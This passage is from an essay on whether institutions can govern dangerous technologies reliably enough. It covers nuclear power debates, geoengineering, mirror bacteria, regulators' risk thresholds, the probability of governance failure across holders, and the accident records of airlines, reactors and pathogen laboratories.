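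Weinberg replied that accident rates can fall as an industry grows. Around 1960, the Swedish aeronautical engineer Bo Lindstrom had calculated that if air travel kept expanding and the accident rate per mile stayed the same, there would be several serious accidents a day by about 2000. Instead, flying became much safer. Weinberg's reply is a good one for any industry that can survive its early accidents, as the airlines did.

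### Does the regime bind everyone?

The Swedish physicist and Nobel laureate Hannes Alfvén thought that human beings could not meet the demands of nuclear energy. In a 1972 statement, which the campaign group Beyond Nuclear reprints in *Nobel Laureate, Hannes Alfven of Sweden, 1972* (2009), he wrote that fission is safe only if critical devices work as they should, people in key positions follow all their instructions, and there is no sabotage or hijacking of transports. He added that no reactor, fuel plant or waste repository anywhere in the world may be in a region with riots, guerrilla activity, revolution or war, and that "no Acts of God can be permitted."

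The claim that a dangerous technology needs everyone to perform perfectly is too strong if taken literally, because a well-designed system can tolerate some failures. At Three Mile Island the equipment failed and the operators made mistakes, but the steel and concrete around the reactor mostly held, and only about 10 to 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped. A 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain, where the reactor had no such containment, released about 20,000. Weinberg also accused his critics of denying human ingenuity. In 1975 a lighted candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled much of the emergency cooling, but the operators improvised and prevented a meltdown.

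Alfvén's condition about war is harder to dismiss. In March 2022, Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe. The plant has repeatedly lost the outside electricity it needs for cooling and has had to rely on diesel generators. By late 2025 there had been no major release of radioactivity, but trained operators and a national regulator could not keep an army away.

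Kneese also worried that, as nuclear power spread, many plants would be in countries with less technical competence and more willingness to take risks, and that ships would carry dangerous material between them. Weinberg's inspectors and large operating companies partly answer this concern, because a regime can bind a few holders more easily than many. But Weinberg did not claim that a regime could bind everyone. In 1978 he thought the best hope was to delay the spread of nuclear weapons, not to stop it. A year later he wrote that nobody could prevent Pakistan or South Africa from making bombs if their leaders wanted them badly enough. He regarded power reactors as a minor part of that problem, since most bomb material came from reactors built for the purpose. If that is right, the second premise may hold well enough for nuclear power even though it fails for nuclear weapons.

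### Does it last long enough?

Kneese wrote that nuclear power would impose a burden of monitoring and management "essentially forever", even if people used it for only a few decades. Estimates at the time were that high-level waste had to be kept out of the environment for at least two hundred thousand years. The Parthenon is only a little more than a hundredth that old. *Plutonium Recycle*, an article by Speth, Tamplin and Cochran against reprocessing nuclear fuel, quotes the biologist James Watson's fear that human survival would depend on containing plutonium for thousands of years longer than civilisation has existed.

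Weinberg replied that waste does not need two hundred thousand years of government, because after about a thousand years it is no more hazardous than the uranium it came from. There is also a natural example of storage without guards. In Gabon, underground uranium deposits formed natural reactors that ran for about 500,000 years. Essentially all their plutonium and many of their other products stayed in place for almost two billion years.

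The two men were partly using different standards. Kneese wanted the waste isolated for as long as it could do serious harm, while Weinberg thought it unreasonable to require waste to be safer than natural ore. But Weinberg's reply includes the useful point that engineers can sometimes make governance unnecessary by putting a hazard into a state that needs no attention. Deep burial may do this for waste, but a running reactor needs attention, as did the surface stores planned in the 1970s, which required continuous cooling.

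Kneese also underestimated how long institutions can last. Some people had compared nuclear waste with the dikes of the Netherlands, which also need permanent maintenance. He rejected the comparison, partly because he wrongly believed that nobody died when the sea broke through the dikes in the 1950s. The 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The Dutch have maintained flood defences through local water boards since the thirteenth century, despite several changes of regime and terrible failures. This record supports the third premise for hazards that a society can survive when its institutions lapse, but not for hazards that allow no lapse. Eight centuries is also very short compared with Kneese's two hundred thousand years.

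### What the regime itself costs

A strict enough regime might control almost any dangerous technology but do more harm than the technology itself. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies require particular arrangements of power. His clearest case is the atomic bomb, which requires a strict, centralised chain of command in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. Winner thought democracies had to stop this kind of control from spreading to the rest of society. He was particularly worried about commercial plutonium, because a theft could create pressure for wiretaps, informers and emergency searches.

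Weinberg accepted that nuclear security meant more order and less freedom. He proposed to limit the loss by restricting the freedoms only of those who worked at the isolated sites, perhaps 200,000 people. They could have taken other jobs, and everyone else would have lived much as before. He also conceded that better technology, higher pay and tighter security might make nuclear power too expensive to compete.

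His reply works only if the dangerous activity can be confined to a restricted site. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes what might be necessary if anyone could cause a catastrophe at home. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, computers would check the recordings continuously, and officers would examine anything suspicious. Bostrom does not present this as an attractive future, and he recognises that a tyrant could use such a system. It would need trustworthy governance of its own for as long as it existed. Anyone defending this kind of regime therefore has to justify the surveillance system, itself a dangerous technology, as well as the original one.

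How much surveillance a society should tolerate depends on what the surveillance would prevent. People who would reject the tag as protection against burglary might accept it if the alternative were the regular destruction of cities. But then the fourth premise is true only because the hazard is extreme, which is a good reason not to create the hazard if that is still possible.

### Is there a safer substitute?

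Kneese proposed phasing out the reactors of his day, cleaning up coal, and spending heavily on solar, geothermal and fusion energy. Fission would remain a standby in case the alternatives failed. Weinberg answered that coal also killed people, through mining accidents and lung disease, and that its carbon dioxide could change the global climate. He favoured developing solar energy as fast as possible, but he expected a fully solar society to be expensive and to use little energy.

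Kneese and Weinberg were each wrong about something important. Kneese called coal's problems "known devils" and did not discuss carbon dioxide in his statement. He also cited an announcement by leaders of American fusion research that a demonstration reactor was possible by the mid-1990s, but none was built. Weinberg was right to worry about the climate, but the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the mid-1970s. The evidence favours Weinberg on the relative safety of coal and nuclear power. Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

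These figures cover accidents and air pollution but not the spread of nuclear weapons, which was part of what Kneese feared. They show that refusing a dangerous technology can be deadly if people use something worse instead. They also mean that the fifth premise can stop being true. A government that approves a technology for lack of alternatives should reconsider when the alternatives improve, which is difficult once a large industry depends on the original decision. In 1978 Weinberg already thought the existing nuclear industry was too big to close quickly without disaster.

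### Building first because others will

Some people defend building a dangerous technology even if these premises are doubtful. They argue that someone will build it anyway, so it is better if someone responsible does. Scientists who feared a German atomic bomb used this argument to persuade the United States to develop its own. The AI company Anthropic has used it to explain why it builds systems it considers potentially very dangerous.

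This argument has a more modest conclusion than the five-premise argument. It can show that building the technology first is less bad than letting someone else build it first, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. Even the modest conclusion requires more than the fact that others will build the technology.

Let *q* be the chance that others build the technology if the responsible group abstains, and *c* the chance that they then cause a catastrophe. If the group builds first, these chances become *q′* and *c′*, and its own programme adds a chance *s*. When all the resulting risks are small, building first reduces the total only if

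*s* + *q′c′* < *qc*.

Suppose *q* is 50 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, so that abstaining leaves a 5 per cent risk. A careful group builds the technology and adds only a 1 per cent risk directly, but its success proves that the technology works and frightens its rivals, which raises *q′* to 80 per cent. If *c′* is still 10 per cent, the total risk is now about 9 per cent, which is worse than if the group had abstained. If the group also develops a safeguard that reduces *c′* to 2 per cent, and its rivals use it, the total falls to about 2.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the group's own safety record matters very little compared with how building first affects everyone else.

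The first atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for this argument. The United States tested it in July 1945 and lost its monopoly four years later, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy made with the help of stolen plans. The project had also begun out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but by late 1944, before the work was finished, there was good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for this reason, but almost everyone else stayed.

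A race can also reduce the care that was supposed to justify entering it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build AI, where each team could move faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger generally grew with the number of teams, so even a responsible newcomer could add to it. Knowing more about rivals' capabilities could increase the danger too. Several rivals can also each believe that they are the responsible one, and all of them will then find the argument convincing.

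The case for building a dangerous technology first is strongest when rivals are demonstrably close to building it, when the first builder can use its lead to stop them or protect everyone, and when that builder will abandon the project if the rivals drop out. If no rivals are close, holding off may allow years to develop safeguards.

### Solar geoengineering

The main proposal for solar geoengineering is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect a small part of the sunlight back into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did something similar and temporarily cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

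The technology is less reversible than this suggests, because greenhouse gases would keep accumulating while the spraying masked their warming. If the spraying stopped suddenly after masking a large amount of warming, most of that warming would arrive within a decade or two, much faster than people and ecosystems could adapt. Researchers call this *termination shock*. Switching off a dangerous machine is usually the right response to losing control of it, but stopping the spraying abruptly could itself be catastrophic.

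The third premise is therefore unusually demanding. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the programme has to continue until people have removed enough of it or slowly phased out the spraying. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argue that this requirement is more manageable than it sounds. A shock would happen only if the spraying had been producing a large amount of cooling and then stopped for more than a few months. Several countries could keep spare aircraft and equipment, and any of them could resume the work if the others stopped.

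Their solution makes the second premise harder to satisfy, because each country with spare equipment could start, increase or redirect the spraying on its own. Many others may be able to do so anyway. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first fifteen years, which dozens of governments could afford. Private companies are also interested, and Stardust, a start-up developing reflective particles, announced $60 million of investment in October 2025.

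Geoengineering also raises a problem of consent, because one programme would change the climate for everyone. Frank Biermann and colleagues argued in 2022 that the present international system could not govern it fairly, and they called for an agreement not to use it. Under their proposal, governments would not fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents for it or deploy it. Supporters of research reply that the poorest countries could suffer most from the warming that geoengineering might prevent, so a ban also imposes a risk on people who did not choose it.

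Cutting emissions is the safer substitute, but it works slowly and does not reverse past warming. The argument from governance is most plausible for a small programme that reduces a temporary peak in temperature while emissions fall, because stopping it suddenly would cause little warming. The argument is weakest for a large programme used instead of cutting emissions, because such a programme would need uninterrupted international cooperation for longer than most states have existed.

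### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the reversed form of each of these molecules. Nobody has made one, and doing so would probably take at least another decade and a great deal of money.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them, including Adamala, had previously worked towards making mirror cells. The group warned that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise them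 either. A mirror bacterium that escaped could therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

They advised that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created", unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Such measures could work well in a careful laboratory, for example by making the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist outside it. But once scientists had published a way to make a contained mirror bacterium, someone else could use most of the same steps to make one without the containment. The second premise would then fail even if the first held for every responsible holder. The third would be at least as hard to meet, because an established population of bacteria reproduces without human help.

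The argument for building first is weak for mirror cells. No rival is known to be close to making one, and a laboratory that succeeded would do most of the difficult work for those that followed. There are also good alternatives to building one. Mirror-image molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and her colleagues did not ask for a ban on making them this way.

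The main objection to their advice is that the evidence is indirect. A mirror bacterium might grow poorly in nature because it could not digest most of the available food. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and that existing bacteria can live on them. Experiments on separate mirror molecules can test parts of the argument, but the most direct test would be to make the organism, which the scientists want to avoid. We would lose little by waiting, and making a mirror bacterium could cause an irreversible catastrophe, so it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one.

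It is less clear where research should stop. Participants in meetings that began in Paris in June 2025 have discussed which earlier steps are also too dangerous. One difficult case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the molecular machine that makes proteins. It could make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the largest remaining obstacles to building a mirror cell.

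## How reliable responsibility would have to be

Anyone who claims that governance makes a risk low enough has to decide how low is enough. Regulators of dangerous industries have set numerical limits on acceptable risk for decades, although they had much smaller disasters in mind.

### What regulators count as tolerable

The best-known figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. Sir Frank Layfield's report on the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station led HSE to explain what level of risk it considers tolerable. HSE first did so in February 1988, comparing nuclear risks with others. It chose to discuss the subject publicly because many people were already worried and deserved an accurate account, though some people thought this would only provoke objections to things that didn't really bother anyone.

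According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a 1992 publication on nuclear risk divided risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry. HSE normally rules out an activity with an *unacceptable* risk, whatever its benefits. If a risk is *broadly acceptable*, HSE does not usually ask for further precautions. A risk between these two regions is tolerable only if the operator has made it *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Under a 1949 English court judgment, an operator can leave out a precaution only if it would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.

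HSE sets the boundaries by a person's chance of dying from the activity in a year. The risk is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public, and broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million for both. A separate HSE guideline for large accidents treats the risk as intolerable if a single industrial site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

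Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an operator that meets the limit must still do better if it can do so cheaply. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation protection rules (National Law Review, 2026).

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying from it is the same as the yearly chance that it happens. HSE's limit for the public would therefore allow a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 1 per cent per century. The calculations below use the century figure.

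This limit is generous because it is based only on a person's own chance of death, which is the same whether they would die alone or with everyone else. Some safety analysts lower the permitted frequency of an accident in proportion to the number of deaths. If they extended HSE's guideline for large accidents in this way, an accident that killed 50 million people would have to be rarer than 1 in 5 billion per year. HSE never meant its guideline for such cases, and nobody could demonstrate that a human institution was that reliable.

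The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains no such numbers. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and justifies how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its protections work less well than expected. It may go ahead with a model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable.

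One reason to avoid numbers is that nobody has the accident records needed to estimate most of these risks. HSE's three categories, too, can apply to risks that nobody can quantify, according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. But the EU code leaves each developer to judge the risk from its own models, and several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If ten developers each accepted a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per century, the combined chance would be almost 10 per cent.

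### The chance of at least one failure

Let *p* be the chance that governance fails at one holder in one year, and assume for now that every failure causes a catastrophe. The holder's chance of getting through the year safely is 1 − *p*. If each year is independent of the others, its chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. For *N* holders that are also independent of one another, the chance that all of them do so is (1 − *p*)^(*NT*). The chance of at least one failure is therefore

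1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*).

For a given *p*, the total risk depends only on *NT*, the total number of holder-years. Ten holders over ten years are as likely to have a failure as one holder over a century. To keep the total risk below a small limit *L*, *p* can be at most about *L*/(*NT*).

The table gives the chance of at least one failure in a century.

| Yearly chance of failure per holder | 1 holder | 10 holders | 100 holders |
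|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A holder with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a century. It may still seem dependable, because most of its staff would finish their careers without seeing a failure. To meet the 1 per cent limit over a century, a single holder needs a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000. If there are ten holders, each needs about 1 in 100,000, so that there is on average one failure among them in 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed.

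### One careless holder

The holders of a real technology are not equally careful. Suppose that nine of ten holders meet the standard of 1 in 100,000, but the tenth has a yearly chance of 1 in 100. The risk over a century is then about 64 per cent, almost all of it from the tenth holder, compared with 1 per cent if all ten met the standard.

Making the nine careful holders ten times safer would reduce the total risk by less than one percentage point. Halving the careless holder's chance of failure would reduce the total to 40 per cent. An inspector with limited time should therefore focus on the worst holder, who is also the most likely to refuse entry. Voluntary standards tend to miss the worst holders, because the organisations that sign them are often already careful.

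### Failures with a shared cause

Holders may also fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in software that they all use. If *p* is correct and holders tend to fail together, the chance of at least one failure is lower than the formula gives, because the failures are concentrated in fewer years. But a bad year may be much worse, since several holders fail at once.

The formula underestimates the risk if *p* leaves out the shared cause. Suppose ten holders each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of failing through their own mistakes. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a war or a defective component defeats the controls raises the risk over a century from 1 per cent to just over 10 per cent, even though each holder behaves as well as before.

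Shared causes of failure especially weaken backup protections. Suppose a laboratory has two barriers, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about 1 time in 900. The fire started by the candle at Browns Ferry was a shared cause of this kind, because it burned cables belonging to several safety systems.

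In rule text for waste disposal sites, the NRC defines *defence in depth* as "multiple independent and, where possible, redundant layers of defense", with no single layer relied on exclusively. Making the layers independent is the difficult part, because two inspectors with the same training and employer may overlook the same fault, and a second signature adds little if the second person trusts the first.

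### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse, which Sandberg uses to support the completion conjecture, also makes governance harder. His examples of the curse are publishing a secret, releasing a new organism and starting a geoengineering programme. He takes the idea from a 2016 paper he wrote with Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Thomas Douglas.

Suppose ten laboratories could release a certain organism, and releasing it would be a mistake. Each studies the question honestly and has only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is 40 per cent. With fifty laboratories, the chance of release rises to 92 per cent. The laboratory that goes ahead will be the one that most overestimated the benefits or underestimated the danger.

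These are chances per decision, not per year. If the holders of a technology face many such decisions, they can soon make a mistake, even if nobody breaks a rule.

Requiring laboratories to agree before release can help a great deal. If a laboratory could go ahead only when at least one other had independently reached the same conclusion, the chance of release would fall from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. If six of the ten had to agree, it would be about 3 in a million. This again assumes that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same misleading experiment, requiring agreement will not protect them. The requirement will also block some beneficial releases.

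Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse is an advantage when the action is good. If ten funders independently consider a useful safeguard and each has an even chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one supports it is 99.9 per cent. This is an argument for funding safeguards from many independent sources while making it harder for a single actor to release something dangerous.

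### When the estimate is wrong

A stated failure rate is only as good as the analysis behind it. Suppose that experts put a holder's yearly chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they have missed something and the true figure is 1 in 100. The expected rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

which is about eleven times the stated rate. Over a century, the chance of failure is about 7 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Most of that comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong, so further refinements to a design that already looks safe may achieve less than checking the analysis again.

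Britain lowered its limit on radiation at work because of such an error. Rules made in 1985 allowed workers a dose of 50 millisieverts a year. According to King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, figures from 1977 implied that this dose would give about 1 person in 1,600 a fatal cancer, which was within the limit of 1 in 1,000. Scientists later reappraised the evidence and found radiation more dangerous than they had thought, which meant regulators had underestimated how many deaths their limit would allow. According to the University of Glasgow, the dose limit is now 20 millisieverts, still based on an annual risk of 1 in 1,000.

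Ruling out such errors takes a very long record without failure. In the example above, a holder with the worse rate of 1 in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century without failing. A clean century should therefore reduce the 10 per cent doubt only to about 4 per cent, and the expected rate would still be almost five times the stated one. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, observers would need around 30,000 holder-years without a failure and would have to assume that conditions had stayed the same throughout. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, so no state has a record nearly that long.

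### How a safeguard or a deadline helps

Governance can be less reliable if something else prevents most of its failures from becoming catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard stops nine failures in ten. To keep the risk of catastrophe within 1 per cent per century, a single holder then needs a yearly chance of failure no higher than 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 each if there are ten holders. Both limits are ten times higher than they would be without the safeguard.

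Shortening the period of governance raises the allowable yearly chance of failure by the same factor. If a technology needs controls for ten years instead of a hundred, one holder can have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and still meet the limit.

The benefits of a safeguard and a shorter period of danger multiply. If a safeguard stops nine failures in ten and the danger lasts only ten years, a holder with a 1 in 100 chance of failure each year just meets the limit. Over a century, the same holder's controls would have a 63 per cent chance of failing. An institution may therefore be reliable enough to manage a temporary danger even if nobody should trust it to do so permanently.

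Both reliefs can disappear, because the calculation assumes that the safeguard still works nine times in ten when governance has failed. An accident may leave the safeguard intact, but a thief who has got past the guards may also know how to get around it. If the same agency maintains the controls and the safeguard, a budget cut may weaken both.

A deadline is also easy to miss. If a project to end the danger takes thirty years instead of ten, the risk roughly triples, and any exposure gap adds to it. People may also accept weaker controls at the start because they expect to need them only briefly. If the project then runs long, those controls are too weak for the time they have to cover.

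### Why US waste rules stop counting on people after a century

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not let anyone rely on people to guard low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated clothing and tools, for more than 100 years after the site's owner takes control from its operator. Under the NRC's *Institutional requirements*, waste from other organisations may go only on land that the federal government or a state owns. The owner or a custodial agency has to control access, monitor the site and carry out minor upkeep for as long as the NRC decides.

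That limit could change. In June 2026 the NRC proposed amending these regulations to let sites develop criteria for accepting waste based on their own characteristics, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal* (2026).

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar rule for more dangerous material, including spent reactor fuel. Under EPA's *Assurance requirements* (2006), operators should maintain *active institutional controls*, such as guards and repairs, for as long as practicable. But analysts calculating how well a site will contain its waste may not assume any benefit from those controls after the first 100 years. These requirements do not cover sites the NRC regulates, which have comparable provisions. EPA's *Active institutional controls* applies the same limit to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository deep in New Mexico's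 salt beds.

The EPA wrote in the Federal Register (1985) that it wanted to protect people without relying on institutions to control the sites for long periods, because "such controls do not appear to be reliable enough" for as long as the waste remains dangerous. The federal government intended to keep control of the sites for as long as possible, but the design had to protect people without that control after the first century.

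The figure of 100 years was based on judgement rather than calculation. The EPA had first proposed allowing reliance for "a few hundred years", but many commenters thought this was too long. By the formula, an institution with a yearly failure chance of 1 in 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of lapsing within one century and 26 per cent within three.

After that, physical barriers have to contain the waste. The EPA's main standard limits how much radioactivity may escape over 10,000 years. Any release with more than a 1 in 10 chance of happening in that time has to be within the limit. Releases with a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 may be up to ten times the limit. The standard doesn't cover anything less likely, such as a new volcano in an area with no volcanic activity.

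Guards alone could hardly meet such a standard. A 1 in 10 chance of failure over 10,000 years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 1 in 95,000. If guards had a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, failure over that period would be practically certain. Rock that has barely changed for millions of years is a better candidate, although people can misjudge rock too.

The NRC objected that calculations of such small probabilities could be too uncertain to show whether a site complied. The EPA kept numerical limits but made the probabilities ten times less strict than in its first proposal, and it asked for a "reasonable expectation" of compliance instead of proof. It didn't use much stricter limits to cover the uncertainty because it thought they might be very difficult to apply.

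Instead, the EPA added requirements that would help if the calculations were wrong. A site needs both engineered and natural barriers, so that one can compensate if the other performs badly. Operators have to monitor the site, and most of the waste must remain removable for a reasonable time in case later generations discover a problem. The EPA also endorsed the NRC's rules for engineered barriers at high-level waste sites. The packages had to last 300 to 1,000 years with essentially no release, and after that no more than one part in 100,000 could escape per year.

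People who don't know what is there are the most likely to break such barriers. The EPA therefore requires permanent markers and records, which it calls passive institutional controls, and discourages sites where people might drill for minerals. It did not expect warnings to work every time, since drillers already wandered into areas that existing records showed they should avoid. For the New Mexico repository, EPA's *Passive institutional controls* allows analysts to assume that markers and records make intrusion less likely for several hundred years at most, but never that they prevent it entirely.

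Salt keeps groundwater away from the waste unusually well, but it is easy to mine and often lies near other resources. If analysts had to assume that everyone would forget the site, they might reject salt in favour of rock that is less likely to attract miners but contains the waste less well. This is partly why the EPA let them give some weight to markers and records, though it refused to count on guards.

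Barriers can replace people at a waste site because nobody needs to use the waste. But a launch crew has to be able to reach its missiles, and a laboratory studying a dangerous virus has to open the freezer. Sealing these hazards away would mean giving up their use, and even that might not be enough. If a state dismantled its warheads and buried the plutonium, people would still know how to make more.

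## How reliable responsibility has been

To keep the risk of catastrophe within 1 per cent per century, a single holder of a dangerous technology needs a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 10,000, and each of ten holders needs about 1 in 100,000. No single institution is old enough to have demonstrated such a rate. But the long combined records of airlines, power companies, laboratories and nuclear-armed states give some idea of what responsible governance has achieved.

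### Commercial aviation

Airlines probably have the best record. Their trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025. The fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025 (newmobility.news, *IATA Safety Report 2025*, 2026).

The improvement goes back much further. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that the risk of death for passengers on commercial flights fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, as Fortune (2025) reported. Flying has become roughly twice as safe every decade, according to MIT News.

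One year's death toll is a poor measure of airline safety, because a few crashes cause most of the deaths. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from 244 the year before. Two accidents accounted for more than 77 per cent of the 2025 deaths.

These rates are per flight, and they look much worse per holder. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and an average safety record would have a fatal accident about once every eleven years. Society can live with that because a crash kills at most a few hundred people, but the same reliability would be far too low for a technology that could kill millions.

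IATA also counts only accidents, not attacks, so it left out the airliner that a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Aviation's record therefore shows how well an industry can prevent mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about preventing deliberate harm.

The record also varies widely between holders. Airlines in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, about six times the world average. IATA reported a rate of 0.98 for airlines on its safety audit register and 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may make airlines safer, but careful airlines may also be more likely to seek and pass it, so the difference doesn't show how much the audit helps.

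### Power reactors

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, compared the number of core melts, accidents in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, with the number that engineers predicted. Power reactors had four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about one per 3,700 reactor-years. This estimate is rough because there were so few accidents, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one per 13,548 reactor-years to one per 1,442.

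Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study had predicted 1 in 20,000. If that had been right for all reactors, the chance of four or more core melts in that time would have been less than 1 per cent.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Rasmussen, because his team studied typical American reactors and Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different. American power reactors alone had one core melt on this count, at Three Mile Island, in 3,731 reactor-years. Even if Rasmussen's figure was correct, there was about a 17 per cent chance of at least one core melt in that time. Later assessments of German and American reactors gave average rates between about one core melt in 250,000 reactor-years and one in 3,000. The observed rate falls within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any rate the industry could have survived would too.

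The result also depends on what counts as an accident. Rose and Sweeting left out military and experimental reactors, and they counted the three melted reactors at Fukushima as one accident because the same tsunami disabled them all. Counting those three separately would raise the rate to about 1 in 2,500. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* uses a broader definition and counts ten core melts in more than 19,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. On the other hand, one of Rose and Sweeting's four accidents, at a Scottish plant in 1967, damaged only a little of the fuel.

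Power reactors ran for roughly another 6,000 reactor-years between 2012 and 2025 without a core melt. This is encouraging, but if the rate were still one per 3,700 reactor-years, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no core melts in that time.

Operators say they learn from every accident. Core melts are too rare to test this claim, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at smaller incidents. In a list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the incident rate fell from about 10 per thousand reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. A shorter list from the *Guardian* showed no clear improvement after the first few years.

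Neither list is complete. Governments have to report significant incidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the public can see the reports for only twelve months. Sovacool's list has 54 accidents in the United States, where the rate in other countries would predict about 15. American reactors may have had more accidents, or Americans may have been better at finding out about them. *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), an earlier paper by the same authors, called for the IAEA to publish more, because people cannot make an informed decision about nuclear power without this information.

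Even the worst of these rates is for reactor damage, which is far from a global catastrophe. The Three Mile Island accident was a core melt, but very little radioactivity escaped.

### Laboratories that handle pathogens

Canada has some of the best data on laboratory accidents, because every licensed laboratory must report when someone may have been exposed to a dangerous microbe or toxin. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures under 1,052 licences, or about one for every fifteen licences that year. The incidents affected 132 people and led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones.

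Most laboratory exposures do no lasting harm. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.6 per cent of the 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024 did not develop an infection.

Investigators attributed 62 per cent of the 2024 incidents at least partly to human factors, which included honest slips and cutting corners. The rate was slightly higher than the 2016 to 2023 average, but the difference was small enough to be chance. If laboratories were learning from their mistakes, the rate should have fallen, unless they were also getting better at reporting them. From 2016 to 2023, government public health laboratories reported about fourteen times as many exposures per licence as private companies, which may be because they do riskier work or report more honestly.

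The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its 230 registered institutions reported 273 releases in 2024. A "release" can be as minor as a possible exposure inside the laboratory, and none of the 273 made anyone ill. The institutions also reported nine losses and no thefts. Since the programme began in 2003, it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public from work in regulated laboratories.

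That is more than 5,000 holder-years without harm to the public. If the records are complete, the yearly chance that an institution makes someone outside it ill is probably below about 1 in 1,700. This is good evidence that regulation can work, but not nearly enough to show that the rate is as low as 1 in 100,000.

The programme's record of no deaths also depends on which laboratories and microbes it regulates. In 2009 a researcher in Chicago died of plague he caught at work, but the weakened strain he was using was exempt from the rules.

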